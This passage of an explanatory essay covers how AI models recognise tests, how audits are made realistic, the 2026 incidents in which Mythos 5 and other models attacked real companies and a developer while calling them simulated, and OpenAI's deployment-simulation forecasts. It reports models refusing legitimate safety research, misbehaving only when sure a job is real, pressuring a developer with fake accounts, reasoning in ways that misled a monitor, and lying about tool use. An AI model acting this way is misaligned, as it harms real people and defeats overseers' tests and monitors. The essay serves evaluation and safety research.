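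In critique refinement, the model running the test writes four versions of each action before taking it. A copy of the tested model criticises anything in each version that looks staged, and the model running the test revises it. After two rounds, another copy of the tested model compares the versions in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that looks more like real use.

The other technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages going in and out. The model then sees the software's own instructions and tool descriptions instead of imitations.

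| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every number rose, though for DISH only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding audits, combining both techniques worked best for every model and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%, which means it still picked out the test about nine times in ten. GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned a test in the text the researchers could see, which included only part of its reasoning.

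Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the institute's experiment with ordinary tasks, starting each simulation from the first message of a real programming session. With either technique alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The early Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, which is a win rate of 38% by the same measure. The two studies used different transcripts and simulations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but newer models seem to find clues in the surroundings that older ones missed.

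Making the audits more realistic also made them drift from what they were supposed to test. The drift was modest for three of the models, but with GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73, because GPT-5.5's criticisms seldom took the purpose of the audit into account. An auditor has to tempt the helper to find out whether it would empty the bank account, but the quickest way to make the scene more believable is to remove the temptation.

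The kind of misbehaviour also changed in the realistic audits. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, typically when it found documented wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits usually gave it someone to turn to, and it reported the problem to them. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits made openly, but in the realistic audits it went along with similar harm that came up gradually during routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Sonnet's kind of failure is probably more relevant for a helper at an accounting firm, and cruder tests would have missed it.

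Auditors could instead spend the extra computing power on longer audits with many more attempts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this, they found more misbehaviour than with critique refinement, but the sessions were less realistic. They recommend longer audits for current models, which rarely appear to game tests, and critique refinement for models that might.

Having a copy of the tested model help write its own test carries another risk. A model trying to recognise audits could suggest details that would later let it identify the test. The researchers saw no sign of this and expect they would notice it in current models, but they didn't investigate further.

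### Suspicion in real work

Developers could also accept that models will suspect tests, and ask whether they suspect real work just as often. If $a$ equals $d$, the first factor in the formula is zero, and the tests give the right answer even for an agent whose behavior depends heavily on its suspicions. Souly and colleagues make this argument about clues in the task. If the helper's real clients also ask for strange transfers at midnight, those requests will make the helper suspicious at the firm, as they do in the test.

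Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 offers a similar explanation for why the model was more willing to help with misuse when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises malicious intent, and it would do the same with real users.

There is some evidence that models suspect real users of testing them. Before its special training, the Qwen model in Donnelly and colleagues' study voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated in 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench and 13.5% of those in the blackmail scenarios. The rate was only about four percentage points lower, at 9.5%, for WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Some WildChat users were trying to trick the chatbot, though, so an accountant's clients would presumably arouse less suspicion. The rate of voiced suspicion is also a poor guide to how often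 models suspect a test without saying so. Replaying real conversations to a new model seems to bring the rates for tests and real conversations even closer together.

Souly and colleagues also happened to see a model behave in real work as it had in their tests. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with simulated safety research that it considered inappropriate. One of the researchers then asked it for help with a real project, which involved editing transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. It refused until the researcher wrote a page explaining why the work mattered. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns refusal rather than theft or sabotage.

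If an agent strongly suspects during real work that it is being tested, that is reassuring only if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test. An agent that thinks nothing in a simulation matters would become more reckless, and Anthropic has found Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the open internet.

An agent that suspects a test nearly everywhere could still defeat the tests if it misbehaves only when it is certain that a job is real. Suppose a helper suspects a test in every test and in 99% of its real jobs, and behaves perfectly whenever it has any doubt. In the remaining 1%, it is certain that the job is real, and it steals in half of those jobs. Its tests will never show a theft, but it will steal 5,000 times in a million real jobs. By the measure that Li and colleagues use, this helper would score 0.505, barely better than guessing,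 because it almost never distinguishes real work from a test. It needs only a few situations that would be impractical for any tester to fake, such as a mailbox holding twelve years of correspondence with thousands of different people.

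## What agents did when they took the real world for a simulation

The helper could also make the opposite mistake and think the accounting firm is another game. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real companies and people while writing in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. The belief that a situation is simulated is usually called simulation awareness, which is slightly misleading because the belief can be false. It differs from evaluation awareness, since an agent may think a bank is fake without thinking that anyone will judge how it treats the bank.

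### Real companies in a pretend exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations.

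Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote that the system was real and still continued. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected its fictional target to install. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that its environment was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 then got into the database of a security company that it hadn't known existed.

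An unreleased research model attacked a company that it mistook for part of the exercise. Later in the run, it noticed that the company was unrelated to the exercise, declared it off limits and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had believed their instructions, and the newest one had behaved best. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

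### Replaying the runs

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models wrote. It had also found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a software fault kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, and during that time it broke into an outsider's machine.

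For the other three incidents, the researchers restarted the runs from saved points, often after changing what the model had seen. A simulator program made up the results of any further actions.

The research model's decision to stop was lucky, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never stopped, and when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it always did. So its behaviour depended on whether it believed the company was real, but it seldom concluded that it was. In replays where the instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its original target gone.

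Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on permission. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's system in about two thirds of replays. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

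Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When the researchers showed fresh copies of it the results from its run, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1%. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only a flat statement that the server was live on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

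Mythos 5 also seemed to forget instructions quickly. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

### The developer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

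In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its exercise by the intended means. It then found a small public software project on GitHub and decided that the project's developer was part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code disguised as a fix. When the developer rejected the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to vouch for it and press for its approval. The developer refused again, and the run ended when its time was up.

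Mythos 5 had reasoned at one point that GitHub was "genuinely real". Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that it also described other users in the same online conversation as real people while treating the developer as part of the simulation. Its belief is therefore hard to explain as general confusion about where it was.

Other companies' models have attacked real targets too. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into a website that shared its name with a fictional company, after testers mistakenly gave them internet access. In September, NBC News reported that Google had admitted that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*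 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), lists the Google case alongside one at Meta.

### Sixteen corrections

An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for the record of its work. The software then has it write a summary and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues used these summaries to test what would have made Mythos 5 stop.

Researchers took a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", which had been used for the people involved, and added as many as 16 corrections. These included that the project had come up only because of a coincidence of keywords, that the developer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. In some trials they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the results so that nothing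 reached the internet. In others they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But after all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 trials. Because the samples are small, the first result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%, and the second with anything from about 3% to 31%.

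The three cases are slightly less damning than they sound, because the edited summary given to Mythos 5 prohibited the attack but still listed it among the next steps. Developers would also normally put a prohibition in the agent's instructions, where the agent might give it more weight. Still, an employee who found "do not attack" and a plan of attack in the same handover notes ought to stop and ask.

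Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside the institute's findings on 23 October, shows that warnings worked much better before Mythos 5 had started the attack than after. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed, according to Infobae. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. This is consistent with the institute's results, because its trials began after Mythos 5 had already posted a deceptive message on the project's page.

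Other models also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven models in the institute's main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

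### A hundred scenarios

One run on one exercise might be a freak, so the institute also built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model has a hacking exercise with a defined target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons models gave in runs where they held back:

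| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

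GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it thought the attack wouldn't work. A more capable model with the same motives might go ahead. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, since it reached the limit on its reasoning length in 153 of 200 runs.

The newest Claude models may also have low rates because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment, whereas the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

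GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and the other models each did so in fewer than 10%. Because Astra stated this so often, the institute left it out of the main analysis of the edited summaries, where its conduct might be weak evidence of what it would do with real access. In the 100 scenarios, Astra's attacks still broke the limits of the exercise it had been given, whether or not the targets were real.

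The absolute rates depend heavily on how researchers build the simulation. In 150 runs of Anthropic's version of these exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The last two figures are far above the institute's, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. Both studies found Mythos 5 much worse than its successors, and that finding is probably safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

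The follow-up studies are limited because they use simulations to investigate a model's false belief that real people were simulated, and in a simulation that belief is correct. Anthropic and the institute have both arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review their incidents.

### Honest mistake

The simplest explanation is the one Anthropic gave in July. Someone told the models that they were in a simulation, and they believed it.

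An agent trained in simulation might reasonably lean that way even without being told. Suppose the helper has experienced 999 games for every real job, and then sees evidence at the accounting firm that is 100 times as likely in a real job as in a game. The odds that the firm is real are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 100 \approx 0.1,$$

or a probability of about 9%. A perfectly honest reasoner could conclude that the firm is probably a game. Anthropic suspects something of this kind, because many of its training environments are simulations, and models may have learned to assume one whenever they are unsure.

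But even a 9% chance that the client is real should keep the helper from emptying the client's account. Anthropic put a similar point to Mythos 5, which at one moment in the replayed run gave a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When the researchers challenged admissions throughout the run that the target might be real, the model switched to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

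An honest mistake explains the early Opus 4.6's behavior fairly well, and perhaps that of Opus 4.7, which was wrong about what it was permitted to do and stopped when someone corrected it. It can't explain why Mythos 5 said that an attack would harm a real person and then carried it out, working from the same notes.

### Reasoning towards the answer it needed

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. It took the file as bait for an attacker, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that the developer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one.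 Very occasionally, it took agreement between independent sources as a sign of an unusually good fake.

Every bad argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were merely careless, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, since less capable Claude models made fewer of them. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of an attack, it became more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack went on, although the new evidence it saw mostly suggested that the developer was real.

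It is harder to show that Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated. Anthropic examined the network's internal activity and found signs of this at 19% of the points where the model did so, but considers its methods too unreliable to settle the matter. A model might also produce one-sided arguments without anything resembling a motive, simply by continuing in the same way after writing forty pages about attacking a simulated person.

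An agent's reasoning that its environment is simulated can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software package run, because the model's explanations led the monitor to treat the run as a simulation. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only messages, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

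### Restraint that belongs to some tasks

Training may also have given Mythos 5 restraint in some kinds of situation and not in others. A model learns much of its judgement about harm by answering questions, and much of its persistence by working on long, difficult tasks. Mythos 5 judged the attack correctly when answering a question but ignored that judgement when working on a task. The dispatcher that could quote the Charter while hiring the cheapest crew had a similar fault.

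Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's training gives this some support. Anthropic had prepared a few environments in which a task was impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting that. It left them out of the final training, partly because it feared they were making the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such environments averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

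In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly or dishonestly towards fake websites and excused this on the grounds that they were fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. These episodes became rarer as training went on, so reward doesn't seem to have been strengthening the habit. Anthropic hasn't found a single cause for what happened later.

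This explanation probably accounts for most of the evidence, with motivated reasoning describing how Mythos 5 reconciled what it did with what it knew. The institute favours such a combination but lacks the training details needed to confirm it. If this explanation is right, Mythos 5's restraint failed to transfer from one kind of task to another, and the move from simulation to reality only made the consequences worse.

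If the developers' games don't penalize the helper for robbing a bystander whom the farmer doesn't care about, the helper may learn that bystanders in games don't matter. That is true in the games, but it becomes dangerous if the helper ever mistakes an accountant's real client for a character in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues write that OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the test isn't real.

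### Behaving well in case someone is judging

A selfish agent behaves well if it thinks someone might be judging it. Cannell wanted to keep this effect out of his simboxes, but the plan to leave an AI unsure whether its chance at power is real relies on it.

Let $B$ be what an agent gains by an attack, $H$ the weight it gives to harming real people, and $s$ the probability it assigns to being in a simulation. If it is in one, let $j$ be the probability that a judge will punish the attack, and $L$ what the punishment would cost. The agent attacks when

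$$B > (1-s)H + s\,jL.$$

The proposal is meant for a completely selfish agent, for which $H = 0$. Raising $s$ then makes the right-hand side larger and the attack less attractive. But for an agent that cares about real people more than it fears judgement, so that $H > jL$, raising $s$ makes the right-hand side smaller. Suppose $B = 10$, $H = 100$ and $jL = 5$. This agent would never attack someone it knew to be real, but it attacks once it is more than about 95% sure that everything is simulated.

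In the 2026 cases, models that doubted their situation was real were sometimes more careful and sometimes less. The institute's researchers found that models generally held back when they suspected a test of their alignment. But in Anthropic's simulated exercises, every severely harmful run involved a model that believed something was fake. In Mythos 5's severely harmful runs, the model usually thought the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of them it thought the network was real and the people on it were bots or actors. Telling an agent that it may be in a simulation could therefore make it more or less careful, depending on whether it expects its behavior there to be judged.

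Mythos 5 had many of the clues that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use to see through a plan to keep it guessing about whether its situation is real. Fresh copies of it read most of those clues correctly, but during its run it still got the answer wrong. This shouldn't reassure anyone who hopes such a plan will work, because its errors favoured whatever belief let it finish the task, which in these exercises was that nothing was real. An agent with a real chance at power would find it more convenient to believe that nobody was judging it, and it could persuade itself of that if it reasoned as Mythos 5 did.

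## Whether behaviour in simulation predicts behaviour in deployment

Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in simulation and in real use. This is easier than establishing a model's beliefs, and researchers may never agree on what Mythos 5 believed about the developer it attacked. On the empirical view of transfer, developers should forecast the difference between the two counts before they release a model and check it afterwards.

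OpenAI has tried this with several versions of ChatGPT, using a method called deployment simulation. Suppose the accounting firm has used an older helper for a year and the developers want to replace it. They take last month's emails and requests, cut each exchange off just before the old helper's reply, and have the new helper write the reply. Nobody sends these replies. The developers work out what share of them are bad and expect about the same share once the new helper starts work.

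### Five steps and 1.3 million conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, $Y$, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model, $X$, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
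4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind and measure how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with $X$ and compare.

The forecast is that a model will show each kind of misbehaviour at the same rate when people use it as when it continues conversations that people had with another model.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The study excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

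For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, although some of the work behind them came after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

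### Hits and misses

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It can be compared with deployment simulation on nine categories of misbehaviour. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were ties rather than predictions in the wrong direction. All three were for extremist content, where the test had found no extremist replies from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change.

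The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues measure the error by the factor separating the forecast $p$ from the real rate $r$, whichever is larger:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{p}{r}, \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so anyone who knew that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare would also get a high correlation.

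A fairer rival is the guess that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team had hypothesised that simulation would beat this guess for GPT-5.4, and the results gave the hypothesis no support. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three. These are some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

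| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was for lying about tools, which tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The last was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Using the old model's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate, at about three times too low.

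The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If graders find $K$ cases in $N$ replies, a forecast of $p$ gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

which measures how surprising the outcome was under that forecast, so lower is better. Compared with repeating the old rates, the simulation lost more on invented facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools.

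Simulation gave the better prediction in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Its advantage on large changes is useful because those matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The simulation also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and its average advantage was statistically significant. However, Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected some of their figures after seeing the outcomes, and one correction made Challenging Prompts look better.

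### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was out, the team could separate these by having it continue its own users' conversations. For any category,

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

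The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, because it compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations. The second measures how faithful the simulated environment is, because it compares simulation with reality on GPT-5.4's own conversations. If one factor is 2 and the other is 1/2, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

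Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment did not match deployment. Without this mismatch, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and has since fixed it.

That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, so their users presumably asked for similar things. If a new model could sign contracts and the old one couldn't, users would start sending it contracts, and records of earlier use would contain no such requests.

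Conversations also change even when the model stays the same. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting ChatGPT's instructions at the time. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Misbehaviour nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later simulated that release, its automated search found the behaviour, so developers could have caught it before release. This was the only significant new misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT during the period.

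For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have appeared about 20 times, and the team assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. One success in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour, is weak support for that assumption, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

### Whether the model noticed

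A simulation built from real conversations should give a model few reasons to suspect a test. To check this, researchers showed complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked which were tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

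The team also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and more than 60% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

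Suspicion of being tested should therefore distort the forecast very little, a considerable advantage over the staged audits that newer models recognise as tests. But this check was easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference in style.

A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* noted that models also mention that they might be in a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, which happens in both real and simulated use.

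### Simulating the tools

Unlike a chat reply, an agent's actions can change things outside the conversation, such as by editing files or sending messages. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could therefore cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so the OpenAI team had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands.

The study used about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The model that simulated the results could look at the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate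 expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

The original session helps most when the new agent does what the old one did, because the simulator can then reuse the old results. It helps less when the agent acts differently, which unfortunately includes any time it does something new and alarming. If the new helper tries to open an account in a partner's name, for example, the simulator has no recorded response from the bank to reuse.

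### Forecasts by outsiders

Because few people outside OpenAI can use its private conversations, the team tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, the team correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

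*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where public chats from WildChat fail to predict real-world misalignment. WildChat conversations are short and seldom involve tools. For the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore learn something about a chatbot from WildChat, but rather little about an agent that manages files and money.

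### Lights that were still on

All of these forecasts concern text and software. In the physical world, someone also has to find out what really happened. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, compared a smart-home simulator with real lights watched by a camera. For some property, such as the light being off, let $V_S$ be the simulator's verdict and $V_T$ the verdict in the real home. They define

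$$\text{Verdict Fidelity} = P(V_S = V_T),$$

$$\text{False Clearance Risk} = P(V_T = \text{fail} \mid V_S = \text{pass}).$$

The second measure is the one a cautious developer needs. It gives the chance that something which passed in simulation will fail in reality.

The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights. The team checked the same trials in the real home in four ways:

| Real-world check | Failures out of 240 |
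|---|---|
| Whether the command had completed when the agent checked | 240 |
| Whether the software reported the right state | 20 |
| Whether the camera saw the right state | 42 |
| Whether the light ended up in the right state | 0 |

The false clearance risk was 100%, about 8%, 17.5% or zero, depending on the definition of "success". The camera's failures all came from checking within a quarter of a second of turning lights off. The team used lamps because a lamp that stays on for a moment harms nobody, but the same mistake could matter with a heater.

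The failures were partly predictable. Zhan and colleagues used some of their trials to estimate how often each kind of check would fail, then tested those estimates unchanged on a new arrangement in which opening a door switched on a lamp. In this test, the original passes came from the home's real software controlling virtual devices. Over eleven sessions and 132 trials, the estimates always beat a baseline that ignored what was being checked. But a simpler table of each device's past delays beat the estimates in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. All the evidence on prediction comes from one home.

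The team also ran 160 of the trials in a second simulator. The two simulators gave the same result whenever both produced one, including when both were wrong. Developers who test the helper in several game engines may therefore get the same false reassurance from each. At two other sites, the simulator's passes were correct in every case the team could check, because the equipment there reported a change only after the device confirmed it. A single figure for how well simulation predicts reality would hide such differences between sites.

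Zhan and colleagues measured whether a result from simulation holds in the real world, not whether an agent's motives do. People who test motives could still make the same mistake. A simulated bank might mark an invoice as paid immediately, while the real one takes two days and sometimes rejects the payment. An agent that immediately tells the supplier "you've been paid" would be telling the truth in every simulation, but at the real firm the money would not have arrived yet.

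### One model in two clinics

Many published alignment scores come from tests of a model by itself, without the software and instructions that will surround it in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such scores can't support claims about deployment. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

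$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it.

In their example, two clinics use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's allergies and other medicines first. The clinics get different behaviour from identical weights, so testing the weights alone could not distinguish a safe clinic from a careless one.

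The team had two outside coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, and only one gave any credit for letting the user steer how the model works. The team drew its criteria from research on how people interact with computers, and accepts that other criteria would have produced a different audit.

The other evidence is an experiment in which three models each answered 15 questions about medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions. Raters who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored each of the 180 answers from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check it. When the instructions asked for uncertainties and assumptions, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. A developer who measured the benefit of these instructions on Claude and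 expected the same from GPT-4o would have been wrong.

The argument is logically hard to dispute, since nobody can work out a function of three variables from only one of them. How much it matters depends on how much behaviour varies with $S$ and $C$. The experiment is small, and although it shows that instructions can make answers easier to check, it doesn't show that they can make a loyal model disloyal.

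Critics object that tests of whole systems are hard to compare because every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers could agree on a few standard sets of instructions and report results for each. Another answer is deployment simulation, which keeps $S$ and $C$ as close as possible to those of the actual product so that the forecast applies to that product. The accounting firm couldn't use OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to predict how the same model would behave with access to the firm's bank account.

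### How far the forecasts reach

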